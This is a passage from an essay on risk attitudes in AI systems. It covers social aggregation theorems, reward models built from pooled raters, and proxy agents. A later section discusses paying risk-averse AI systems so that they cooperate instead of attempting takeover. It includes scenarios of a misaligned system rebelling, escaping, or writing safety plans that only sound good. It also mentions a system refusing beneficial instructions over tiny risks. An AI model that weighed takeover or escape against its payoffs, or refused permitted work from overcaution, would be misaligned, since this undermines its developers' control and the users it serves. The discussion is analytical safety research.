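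The observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

To see why, suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, have each asked an agent for a concert ticket. For each, getting in has a utility of 1 and missing the concert has a utility of 0. A coin flip for a single ticket gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If some certain outcome also gives each of them 0.5, both are indifferent between it and the flip, so the observer must be indifferent too. The observer also maximizes expected utility, so W for the certain outcome must be halfway between W for "only Ana gets in" and W for "only Ben gets in". The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, so W can't curve as people's utilities change and must be a weighted sum.

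The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, and doubling the numbers on Ana's scale halves her weight. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that nothing in the theorem justifies this. A common convention, used in the examples here, sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. It assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone.

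The theorem also requires people to agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben consider a bet in which the winner gains 20 units of utility and the loser loses 25. If each believes they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 units, so both want to bet. But together they lose 5 units whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato use the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people want the same thing for incompatible reasons. They also explain that Harsanyi's assumptions contradict one another when two people differ in both utilities and probabilities. A designer can reduce the problem by telling all raters the same odds.

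### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi read the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the sum need not measure welfare. If u represents someone's preferences, u³ ranks all their lotteries in the same order. u differs in that we can calculate its value for a lottery by averaging over the possible outcomes. The axioms don't imply that equal increases in u are equal gains in welfare.

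Suppose Ana has the concert-goer's scales, with a balcony seat at v = 0.60 and u = 0.75. Ben also places it at v = 0.60 but is relatively risk neutral, so his u is 0.60. If there is one balcony seat and neither has a ticket, maximizing the sum of u gives it to Ana, because she gains 0.75 and Ben only 0.60. If both have balcony seats and one of them can move to the front row, Ben gets the upgrade, because he gains 0.40 and Ana only 0.25. In each case the two would gain equally on v, so Ana's dislike of gambles determines who gets the seat even though neither choice involves any chance.

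In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls Sen's criticism, which John Weymark developed further, "a semantic storm in a teacup". On this account, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise numerical scale before decision theory existed, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise using u.

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, replies with a thought experiment. Suppose you care only about one person's welfare and know that they are in pain, but not how much. Either the pain is severe and the person likes taking risks, or it is milder and the person avoids them. If u measures welfare, then for some levels of pain you should be indifferent between the two cases. Cibinel thinks you should hope for less pain, but grants that the example isn't conclusive. Even if Greaves is right about the word "welfare", a designer who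 has measured both scales still has to decide which one to add up, because they can lead to different decisions about who gets the balcony seat.

### One ticket and two people

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the observer maximizes expected utility. Suppose the agent has one ticket and can either give it to Ana or flip a coin to choose between Ana and Ben. Exactly one of them gets the ticket either way, so Harsanyi's sum is the same for both options. Diamond preferred the flip because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

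Harsanyi answered that chance had already determined who would be Ana and who would be Ben, so another lottery would not make the outcome fairer. This isn't very convincing, since the same reasoning would justify giving Ana every scarce good.

*The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) compares Diamond's case with one by the philosopher John Broome. Under one policy, a coin flip decides whether Ana and Ben both get tickets or neither does. Under another, it decides which of them gets the only ticket. Each has a 50% chance of a ticket under both policies, but Broome argued that someone who cares about equality should prefer the first, because it leaves Ana and Ben equally well off however the coin lands.

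The table applies four rules to these policies:

| Rule | Both or neither | One of them, by coin flip | Ana for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over people and chances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ex ante: square root of each person's expected welfare, averaged over people | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Ex post: square root of people's average welfare in each outcome, averaged over the coin flip | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
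| Ex post: equal-level rule, averaged over the coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any ex ante rule ranks "both or neither" and the flip for one ticket equally, because it uses only each person's chance of getting a ticket, which is 50% in both cases. The ex ante rule in the table also ranks the flip above giving the ticket to Ana, as Diamond does.

Broome's two policies get different values if we take the square root of people's average welfare in each outcome. "Both or neither" is worth 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.50. With one ticket, average welfare is 0.5 however the coin lands, so the policy is worth √0.5 = 0.71. This rule ranks the policy that always leaves one person with nothing higher because it penalizes the risk that everyone loses together, which is different from penalizing inequality.

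The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed the equal-level rule, which replaces each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose society ranks final outcomes by adding the square roots of people's welfare. An outcome in which one person has 1 and the other has 0 is then as good as one in which both have 0.25, because √0.25 + √0.25 = 1. The rule ranks "both or neither" higher, as Broome did.

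### What each order gives up

Ex post aggregation can override a preference that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato compare two lotteries in which a coin flip decides which of two people gets the larger amount of welfare. The first gives one person 9 and the other 81, and the second gives them 25 and 64. Each person's expected welfare is 45 in the first lottery and 44.5 in the second, so both prefer the first if they maximize expected welfare. But a society that adds the square roots of their welfare in each outcome scores the first lottery at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13. It chooses the second, against both people's preference, because the final result is less unequal.

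Ex ante aggregation respects the shared preference but ignores how unequal the final result will be. If it also favours equal chances, it violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however chance turns out. In the table, the flip for one ticket is worth 0.71, although each of its possible results is worth only 0.50. An agent that recalculates after the coin has landed in Ana's favour would therefore flip again, and would never hand over the ticket unless it remembered that Ben had already had his chance.

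The choice also affects how much a society spends on different dangers. Threats such as pandemics and terrorist attacks put everyone at a small risk but badly harm only a few. Citing the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, Mongin and Pivato note that ex post rules that penalize inequality typically lead to more spending on preventing such threats. Rare failures of a widely used chatbot can have the same pattern, with each user facing a tiny risk beforehand and a few people ending up much worse off than everyone else.

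### Why plain averaging hides the choice

We can write any policy as a table with a row for each way chance could turn out and a column for each person. If pᵢ is the probability of row i, uⱼ is person j's utility and xᵢⱼ is what person j gets in row i, Harsanyi's rule gives the same total whichever way we add:

Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ(xᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ Σᵢ pᵢuⱼ(xᵢⱼ)

Two modest conditions apply to how society ranks such tables. Replacing one row with a better distribution should improve the table, whatever is in the other rows, and so should replacing one person's column with a lottery that the person prefers, whatever the others get. Suppose the ranking meets both conditions, is complete, transitive and continuous, and treats an increase in any entry as an improvement. A 1948 result by Nataf, which Li and colleagues draw on, shows that the value of the table must then be a sum of separate values for its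 entries.

Such a sum cannot represent interactions, such as a loss that matters more when everyone else loses too. To allow them, we must give up either the condition on rows, as Diamond did, or the condition on columns, as Broome did. For one person facing risk, rank-dependent theories offer a compromise. They drop the independence axiom but still count an option as better when one of its results improves. Li and colleagues' central point is that this compromise is no longer available once we combine risk with people, or with time.

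Risk-averse objectives have this problem. If a designer applies the risk function r(p) = p² to people's average welfare, "both or neither" is worth 0.25 and the flip for one ticket is worth 0.50. Under CVaR over the worst half of cases, the values are 0 and 0.50. The designer meant to change only how the system treats chance, but the value of letting Ana win on heads now depends on whether Ben also wins on heads.

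Li and colleagues recommend keeping the condition on rows, other things being equal, which favours ex post aggregation. They do so because only one row can come true, so what would have happened in one row can't physically affect what happens in another, whereas people live in the same world and can affect one another. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give people's own preferences about the risks they face. It also won't persuade someone who agrees with Diamond that Ben's lost chance matters even after the coin has landed.

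### Risk attitudes in the ranking of outcomes

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that u combines a person's welfare with their attitude to "intrinsic risk", meaning risk in welfare itself. This resembles Dyer and Sarin's distinction between riskless value and relative risk attitude. Dietrich's measure of welfare captures intensity but relies only on ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their own comparisons of how well off they are.

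Harsanyi's theorem, expressed in terms of welfare, then supports prioritarianism, which gives a gain more weight the worse off the person who receives it. Suppose everyone has the concert-goer's scales and v measures welfare. Getting a balcony seat instead of missing the concert increases welfare 1.5 times as much as moving from the balcony to the front row. On u it counts three times as much, 0.75 against 0.25. Adding up u therefore favours people without tickets, and this priority comes entirely from how people feel about gambles. If they were relatively risk-seeking, the same sum would favour those already better off.

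*Welfare vs. Utility* also argues that Harsanyi implicitly assumes society is neutral to intrinsic risk, which overrules people's own attitudes. Dietrich's alternative, "risk-impartial utilitarianism", gives society the average of people's attitudes. When everyone has the same attitude, a simple way to apply this is to average v across people within each outcome and then apply their common curve, v^0.563 for our concert-goers. If one draw gives everyone the same result, this method agrees with what each person would choose. But it values the flip for one ticket at 0.5^0.563 = 0.68 and "both or neither" at 0.50, although everyone is indifferent between them. The mismatch arises because the method applies people's attitude to risk to an average that no single person experiences.

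Cibinel shows that the underlying conflict doesn't depend on expected utility. Suppose a coin flip gives 10 units of welfare to one of two people and 0 to the other, and the alternative gives each person 5. If both people are risk-seeking, they may prefer the flip. If we respect this preference, at least one of the flip's results must be better than 5 each. The two results differ only in who gets the 10, so both must be better. If both people are risk-averse and prefer 5 each, then by the same reasoning 5 each is better than either result of the flip. The ranking of the final outcomes reverses even though the amounts of welfare are the same. A society that respects unanimous preferences about risk therefore can't rank final outcomes by welfare alone.

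Cibinel considers two ways of accepting this conclusion. One is to add up people's utilities, which treats people differently because of their risk attitudes even when nothing is uncertain, as in the choice of who gets the balcony seat. The other is to rank an outcome by whether everyone preferred the act that led to it, so a disaster that follows from a gamble everyone preferred would rank above a comfortable result of a safer plan. Cibinel proves that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and dominance faces a version of one of these problems. If a designer wants to respect unanimous preferences, a reward model trained on cautious raters may therefore rank final outcomes incorrectly for bolder users, even if it measures everyone's welfare perfectly.

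Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar conflict before we add anyone's welfare together. They ask how to compare the situations of two people and prove that no ranking satisfies all of these principles:

- Statewise dominance: if one person's situation is at least as good as another's however chance turns out, it is at least as good overall.
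- Pareto: comparisons between lotteries for the same person follow that person's own preferences.
- Irrelevance of risk attitudes without risk: when nothing is uncertain, two people who rank certain outcomes in the same order are equally well off with the same outcome.

Ana and Ben, with u = 0.75 and u = 0.60 for a balcony seat, illustrate the proof. They are equally well off in the front row, in the balcony or without a ticket. If each has a 75% chance of the front row, they will be equally well off whatever happens, so by dominance the gamble is equally good for both. Ana finds the gamble as good as a certain balcony seat, so it should be as good as one for Ben, but he prefers the gamble.

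We could give up dominance and compare certainty equivalents. Suppose someone whose utility is the square root of income has an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000, while a risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. Their certainty equivalents are 22,500 and 23,000, so the first person counts as worse off despite having more money in either outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this the least attractive option.

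They consider the other two reasonable. Giving up Pareto lets us use one common scale for everyone, as a plain average of v does, but this may expose cautious people to risks they would refuse. Giving up the irrelevance of risk attitudes lets us use each person's u, which follows their choices between gambles, but then their risk attitudes also affect who gets the balcony seat. A designer who says that the reward measures "what people want" has probably made this choice without noticing.

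### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi also argued for averaging utilities by imagining someone who chooses the rules for a society without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being each person. If they maximize expected utility, they will choose the rules that give the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls placed people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" but rejected the use of probabilities there. He argued that people would choose rules that make the worst-off position as good as possible.

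Mongin and Pivato note the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that impartiality alone doesn't determine how to rank societies. Someone behind the veil of ignorance also needs an attitude to risk, and observers with different attitudes will rank societies differently.

Buchak applies risk-weighted expected utility to this choice. Suppose there are two people with welfare x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is the lower, and the observer has r(p) = p². With an equal chance of being either person, the observer values the society at

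x₁ + 0.5²(x₂ − x₁) = (3x₁ + x₂)/4

With three people, the same calculation gives (5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃)/9. The weights on people are derived from an attitude to chance, and they match those that Mongin and Pivato give for the Gini social welfare function, a standard way of ranking unequal distributions. Buchak concludes that everyone's interests matter but those of the relatively worse off matter more, which puts the result between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's concern for the worst position.

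An observer behind the veil still has to choose the order. If the observer applies r to the coin flip and their own identity together, Broome's two policies both give them a 50% chance of a ticket, and each is worth 0.25. If the observer applies r only to identity within each outcome and then averages over the coin flip, "both or neither" is worth 0.50 and the flip for one ticket is worth 0.25.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

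To train a standard reward model, developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single score to each option, which differs from all of the methods above. If raters compare every pair of options equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each option's predicted shares of wins against the others add up to the same total as its actual shares. Since an option's predicted total rises with its score, the options with the most wins get the highest scores.

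This ranking matches that of the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The result can look like risk aversion. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to someone who wants to see a concert: wait for a returned front-row ticket, buy a balcony seat, or buy a balcony seat with a restricted view. Sixty bold raters rank them in that order. The other 40 rank the unrestricted balcony seat first, the restricted-view seat second and waiting last.

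| Answer | Share of wins against waiting | Against the balcony | Against the restricted view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Balcony | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Restricted view | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The balcony gets the highest score, although 60% of raters would rather wait. The fitted model predicts that the balcony will beat waiting in about 58% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. Without the restricted-view seat, which nobody ranks first, waiting would score higher. With that seat included, cautious raters rank the balcony two places above waiting, while bold raters still rank waiting only one place above the balcony. So the pooled reward's apparent caution depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

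The order of aggregation depends on what the raters saw. Aggregation is ex ante if they judged a lottery, such as "wait, with a 70% chance of a ticket", because each rater evaluated the lottery and fitting the reward combined their evaluations. It is ex post if they judged finished results, because fitting the reward combined their opinions of each result and the training objective then accounted for chance. A designer can therefore choose the order by changing what the raters are shown.

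An objective that gives extra weight to the least satisfied raters, like the risk aversion over annotators that Horwitz and colleagues studied, reduces inequality only if the raters' scores represent the interests of different people or groups. If ten raters disagree about advice for one user, the objective protects minority opinions about what is good for that user, the only person the advice affects.

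### Risk aversion applied to a pooled reward

Suppose Ana and Ben both have the concert-goer's scales, and the designer has accurate scores for each. The agent can buy two balcony seats or wait for two front-row tickets. If it waits, a single draw decides whether both get in or neither does. Each wants at least a 75% chance of getting in before giving up the balcony. The table shows when the agent would gamble under different objectives, and the value each objective gives to Broome's two policies. "Curve" means raising a number to the power 0.563, and every objective averages over chance last.

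| Objective | Gambles for both from | Both or neither | One of them, by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of v | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of u | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Curve applied to the average of v in each outcome | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Curve applied to the average of u in each outcome | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Curve applied to each person's u | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal-level rule applied to u | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

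Applying the curve to the average of u double-counts risk aversion. At 80%, both people want to wait, but the agent buys the balcony seats. The size of the error depends on how correlated people's results are. If a million people each had an independent 80% chance, their average u would almost certainly be very close to 0.80. Waiting would then score 0.80^0.563 = 0.88 and the balcony 0.75^0.563 = 0.85, so the agent would wait, as everyone wants. Testing with independent users could therefore fail to reveal double-counting that appears when one event affects them all.

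Applying the curve to each person's u might look like a concern for people who end up with nothing, and a designer could defend it as prioritarian. But it also means refusing the shared gamble at 80%, which both people want. A concern about inequality can't explain that refusal, because the gamble would leave them equally well off whatever happened. Shared gambles are therefore a good way to distinguish risk aversion from concern about inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber treat them as the least controversial cases for respecting unanimous preferences, because everyone is "in the same boat".

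The equal-level rule accepts the shared gamble whenever both people do, and it ranks "both or neither" above a flip for one ticket. It therefore takes inequality into account without counting anyone's risk aversion twice. According to Mongin and Pivato, Fleurbaey proved that only rules of this form satisfy statewise dominance while respecting unanimous preferences both when nothing is uncertain and when everyone shares the same fate. The rule still doesn't meet Diamond's objection, because it ranks flipping a coin for the ticket the same as giving it to Ana.

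The equal-level rule needs separate scores for different people or groups, and pooling them into a single reward removes those scores. The effect of applying a curve or CVaR to the pooled reward depends only on how that one number varies with chance. If raters judged options with the chances stated, this counts their caution a second time. If they judged finished results on a riskless scale, it adds caution that was missing, mostly about events that affect many people together. It doesn't respond to the gap between Ana and Ben in either case. To reduce that gap, the designer has to keep their scores separate and combine them within each outcome before averaging over chance.

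## Deciding whose risk attitude the system should have

A designer may want to correct people's caution instead of reproducing it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of retirement savings, where people who choose the safe option for every investment will very probably retire with less than they could have had. Financial advisers therefore usually offer a few ready-made packages instead of asking clients about each investment.

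A developer needs the same measurements to correct a person's risk attitude as to copy it. Suppose the developer decides that the ticket agent should wait for a front-row seat only if the chance is at least 80%, although the concert-goer would accept 75%. If the scores are on v, the risk function p^2.289 gives that threshold. If they are on u, the same function raises it to 88%. The developer can defend five of those 13 percentage points of extra caution as policy, but the other eight come from counting the concert-goer's risk aversion twice.

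### Copying the user or limiting the system

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy agent copies its user's risk attitude because it represents the user, as a personal assistant does. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer fixes or tightly limits, and users judge it by its results. The investment funds in a workplace pension work like this. In one adviser's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14% along the way, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can choose between these portfolios but are not offered one made up entirely of stocks.

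The case for copying the user's risk attitude rests mainly on autonomy. Suppose an adviser secretly stakes a cautious person's savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving the person slightly richer. If the person was cautious only as a strategy for having money, the bet did them no harm. If they also cared about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser harmed them despite winning. Clatterbuck and colleagues think this second view favours copying, while the first allows for a tool with a better strategy than the user's own.

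Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), distinguishes three positions on choosing for someone else. We may use any reasonable risk attitude, including our own; we must use one particular attitude, whatever the other person's is; or we must defer to theirs. Her example is a choice between a treatment that is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The average loss from the second is 1.8 years, but a patient who values every year equally could still reasonably prefer the first. Health economists often measure the value of health states without involving risk and then average those values over the possible outcomes, which favours the second treatment for every patient. A designer who averages v does the same, and this imposes risk neutrality on everyone, although it may seem to leave risk attitudes out.

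Thoma also cites a meta-analysis which found that what people choose for others is only weakly related to what they predict those others would choose. Raters whose scores train a reward usually judge answers to somebody else's question, so the caution in those scores may reflect neither the raters' own risk attitudes nor the user's.

Harm to third parties is a reason to limit how far a system follows its user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose self-driving car therefore goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Speeding reduces the passenger's risk of being late by putting pedestrians at risk. Large numbers of bold agents could also affect everyone else, for example by driving up prices until cautious people have to take risks they dislike to participate in a market.

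Developers also have to consider liability. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. But a company can arrange for someone else to take the blame. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the test driver, although Uber had disabled an automatic braking system and the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that asking a user to approve a plan at the last moment doesn't make the user meaningfully responsible for it. The user needs time and needs to know the odds. They suggest that after a bad result, an agent could say, for example, that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether the user still wants it to make such decisions. The developer would learn more about the user's risk attitude from the answer than from a rating of the result.

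A developer can't avoid the decision by leaving a model's risk attitude alone. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports experiments with tasks such as flying a drone in uncertain wind and choosing an investment strategy, and concludes that some models already have stable risk attitudes.

There are many arrangements between fully copying each user's risk attitude and using a single fixed profile. A developer can copy users within limits, start from a default that adjusts to each user, or fix a different attitude for each field, so that an agent is more careful with savings than with restaurants. Liu and colleagues trained a model that takes its level of caution as an input. It would suit copying within limits, since the developer could let users set the level within a restricted range. They also describe an earlier method, Prompt Risk Control, which enforces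 a limit without retraining by selecting prompts for which a statistical upper bound on the average or worst-case loss is low enough.

For agents that act mainly for one person, copying that person's risk attitude within limits seems the best of these options. This also affects where to put the risk aversion. If users have different attitudes but share one reward model, the reward should be on v and the objective should contain each user's own curve or risk function. If a tool has one fixed attitude, the risk aversion can go in either place.

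### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

New users haven't revealed a risk attitude, and people affected by an agent's actions may never get the chance to. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, relies on the principle that we should use a person's risk attitude if we know it and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

Buchak supports the principle with an example about a car pool. A driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission before driving them anyway. The driver doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if everyone turns out to have preferred the risk. The example is persuasive, but our reaction may owe more to how much worse a serious injury is than a late arrival than to any general rule about risk.

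Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An investor with an overcautious adviser has a lower chance of a comfortable retirement and can reasonably complain about it. On their view, a developer who thinks losses matter more is already assuming a strong kind of risk aversion.

In the ticket example, suppose half of an agent's users are cautious and require a 75% chance of the front row, while the other half are relatively risk-neutral and require 60%. Mistaking either kind of user for the other can lower that user's utility by up to 0.15 on their own scale. With everyone's worst and best outcomes set to 0 and 1, the two mistakes are equally bad, so preferring to err on the side of caution needs further justification.

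The default can also be demanding. If reasonable risk functions range from p to p³, users' thresholds range from 60% to 84%, and the agent would have to use 84% for every user it doesn't know. According to Thoma, a less extreme alternative for public risks is to use the population's average risk attitude.

Other philosophers have questioned the default. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes take more risk for another person than maximizing expected utility would recommend. We would need a reason that the person could accept even if the gamble failed, and Hecht thinks this is easiest to give when all the options are bad. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, considers applying the default to future people, whom we cannot ask. Some philosophers have claimed that this makes preventing human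 extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival carries risks of its own. Mogensen disputes their reasoning. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a single scheme for both known and unknown risk attitudes, which links taking risks for one person to distributing benefits among many.

In practice a developer can often ask new users to rate themselves, and keep a default for people who can't answer.

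### Caution about the system's own resources

An AI system could also have a risk attitude of its own. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AI systems safer by training them to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing marginal utility. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may have little to lose by trying to seize power. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate, but a risk-neutral system with a good chance of success would cooperate only for an enormous sum.

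Thornley and MacAskill show how risk aversion lowers the price. Suppose a system has the CARA utility function from earlier, with a = 0.01 and wealth in dollars. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of gaining W dollars and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developer will really pay the promised x dollars. Utility never reaches 1 however large W is, so rebelling is always worth less than 0.5. Cooperating is at least as good if

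0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5

which rearranges to exp(−0.01x) ≤ 0.01/0.51, or

x ≥ 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18

So the system prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any sum, even one worth the whole universe. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would require 98% of W instead of $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 now is worth about as much as a wage of 10 cents a day.

In general, if the system thinks it has a chance q of receiving payment and a chance s of rebelling successfully, the developer needs to offer at most (1/a) × ln(q/(q − s)). With s at 50%, $71 is enough if q is 99%, and $622 is enough if q is only 50.1%. But if q is no higher than s, some prizes are so large that no payment can outweigh them. Whether the system accepts the deal therefore depends much more on whether it trusts the developer than on how much the developer can afford.

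The value of a can vary widely. At a = 0.000001, a system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 and would need to be paid about $3.94 million to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill think this could still be affordable for a very capable system. Above about 0.07, a is too high, because the system would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

### Why they curve the utility function

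One of Thornley and MacAskill's four reasons for preferring CARA to weighted probabilities is that CARA utility has an upper limit, and the calculation above depends on that limit. Suppose a system values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². Rebelling is then worth 0.50² × W and cooperating 0.51² × x, so the developer would have to offer 96% of W. With r(p) = p^10, the developer would still have to offer 82%. But this is an argument against unlimited value, since a designer could combine a risk function with a value scale that has a maximum.

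Their other reasons count more directly against weighting. A CARA agent ignores its wealth and independent gambles elsewhere, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Its behaviour is also easy to reward accurately, whereas a trainer who wanted an agent with r(p) = p² would need to know what else the agent expected to receive.

The remaining reason is stability under reflection. A capable system might reconsider its preferences and abandon any that seemed defective. CARA preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a bookmaker can't exploit them in the way described earlier, and long-run arguments don't affect them. Thornley and MacAskill admit that choosing the $394 seems unwise, and that CARA describes people's preferences badly. These objections matter less than they would for a proxy agent, because the proposal isn't meant to copy anyone's preferences.

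### A payment scheme that leaves the reward alone

Under this proposal, the user's attitude to tickets can stay in the learned reward, and the objective can stay a plain average. The added risk aversion applies to the system's own resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare such a system to hedge fund traders, who are mostly cautious about their own wealth but whose bonuses encourage them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money.

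The bonuses have to account for the agent's own risk aversion, though. Suppose a ticket agent with a = 0.01 cares only about its pay, and the developer pays it $100 times the concert-goer's utility, which is $100 for the front row, $75 for the balcony and nothing for no ticket. The agent will then wait only if the chance of the front row is at least 83%, instead of the concert-goer's 75%. The payments already reflect the concert-goer's caution, and the agent adds its own caution about pay, which has the same effect as double-counting risk aversion. Paying the agent $64 for the balcony instead of $75 brings the threshold back to 75%.

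Thornley and MacAskill's payment rule makes this kind of adjustment automatically. In Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, the developer pays the system after each step of training and shows it the amount. If A is the system's wealth before the step and R is the reward for the step, the payment P must raise the system's utility by a fixed multiple β of the reward:

u(A + P) − u(A) = βR

For CARA utility, and leaving out discounting, this gives

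P = −(1/a) × ln(1 − βR × exp(aA))

When we add up the steps, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the system's final utility equals its starting utility plus β times its total reward. Whatever raises the average reward therefore raises the average utility of its pay by a proportional amount, and the two rank all policies in the same order. With a = 0.01, β = 0.1 and no initial wealth, the payments are:

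| Total reward | Total payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 2 | $22 |
| 4 | $51 |
| 6 | $92 |
| 8 | $161 |

A plan that always earns a reward of 4 and a plan with an even chance of 0 or 8 have the same average reward, so ordinary training treats them as equally good. In dollars, it treats a certain $51 as equal to a coin flip worth about $80 on average, as a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would. A total reward of 10 would require an infinite payment in this example, so the developer has to cap rewards and wealth and keep β small. Negative rewards lead to fines.

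The scheme has no effect on risk attitude if a task has only two possible outcomes, since every agent that wants money will then maximize its chance of the larger payment. Thornley and MacAskill reply that most training already includes finer differences, such as penalties for long answers, and that developers could also let a system bet on its own success.

A more basic limitation is that, because the reward doesn't change, a system that ignored its payments completely would score just as well in training as one that cared about them. The method makes risk aversion over money consistent with everything that training rewards, but it can't ensure that the system learns to care about money at all. Thornley and MacAskill's other method, Resource Lottery Training, tests the attitude more directly. It offers a system real choices, such as $4 for certain or a coin flip for $10, and rewards the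 choice that fits the intended utility function. At a = 0.01 the flip is worth about $4.88, so training would reward taking it. But the trainer has to know what probabilities the system assigns to the outcomes.

### Objections and answers

Some online critics of the proposal thought it conflicts with more important goals. They argued that solving hard problems or running a company means taking risks with resources, and that a system that works for payment isn't doing good for its own sake. Thornley answered that the risk aversion concerns only the system's own resources and is a failsafe, and that developers should still aim first for a system with good goals. During the lottery training, developers could instruct the system to choose the cautious option, so that a system that simply follows instructions passes without changing its goals.

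Another critic suspected that risk-averse systems would wait until a takeover was likely to succeed, whereas a bolder system might try too early and fail, giving the public striking evidence of the danger. Thornley pointed out that developers can't get this evidence without risking a successful takeover. A developer could instead give a system some money, tell it to donate it all to a particular charity, and promise that nothing will happen if it disobeys. A misaligned system would have a reason to spend the money on its own goals. The critic still thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously, but on balance preferred risk-averse systems to risk-neutral ones.

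If a system is paid only when people accept its plan for making later systems safe, and the plan is hard to check, the system has a reason to write one that sounds good. Thornley proposed paying it a wage for as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it misbehaving, and a separate bonus once people can judge its work properly. The bonus gives the system a reason to do good work, provided it expects people to be around later and to judge correctly. The bonus must also make up for the delay. At a 10% discount rate, an offer worth $394 today becomes about $633 if the system has to wait five years for it.

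Critics also asked what happens if an enemy threatens to destroy everything the system has unless it helps them. Thornley replied that the developers' own offers and penalties should be more credible, because developers can watch the system more closely than an enemy can, have a record of keeping their promises, and can stage fake threats as tests. One critic answered that the system would then be cooperating mainly from fear of loss, and that the developer is also a constant threat to whatever the system has saved, so escaping might come to look safer than staying.

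According to Thornley, such a system effectively cares only about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day it can earn this in 40 days, while an escape attempt might fail at once. This argument is convincing about money the system could gain, but less so about money it already has. With a = 0.01 and $1,000 in savings, losing everything is about 22,000 times as bad as gaining another $400 is good. Letting the system spend its pay quickly would probably help, since there would be less for anyone to take away.

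Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related problem with their proposal. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. If a system valued human welfare this way, for example, with a = 0.01, it would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of ending up 2,000 units below zero. It might refuse very beneficial instructions because of tiny risks. They therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare, and recommend it for systems whose main goal is to follow instructions within fixed rules.

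They also accept that the deal fails for a system so powerful that a rebellion would almost certainly succeed. They hope developers can use the work of earlier, less powerful systems to make that one safe. Even for the earlier systems, developers can offer only small gambles in training and have to hope the caution extends to enormous ones. Thornley and MacAskill report that in initial experiments it did so substantially but imperfectly.

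## Testing whether a trained system counts risk aversion twice

A reviewer can measure how cautious a trained system is by offering it gambles and finding the lowest odds of winning at which it gives up the safe option. If the people it serves would gamble at lower odds, the system is too cautious. Further tests can then show whether the excess caution comes from the learned reward, the objective or both.

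### The procedure

1. Choose several triples of outcomes from the system's real work, each with a Worst, a Middle and a Best.
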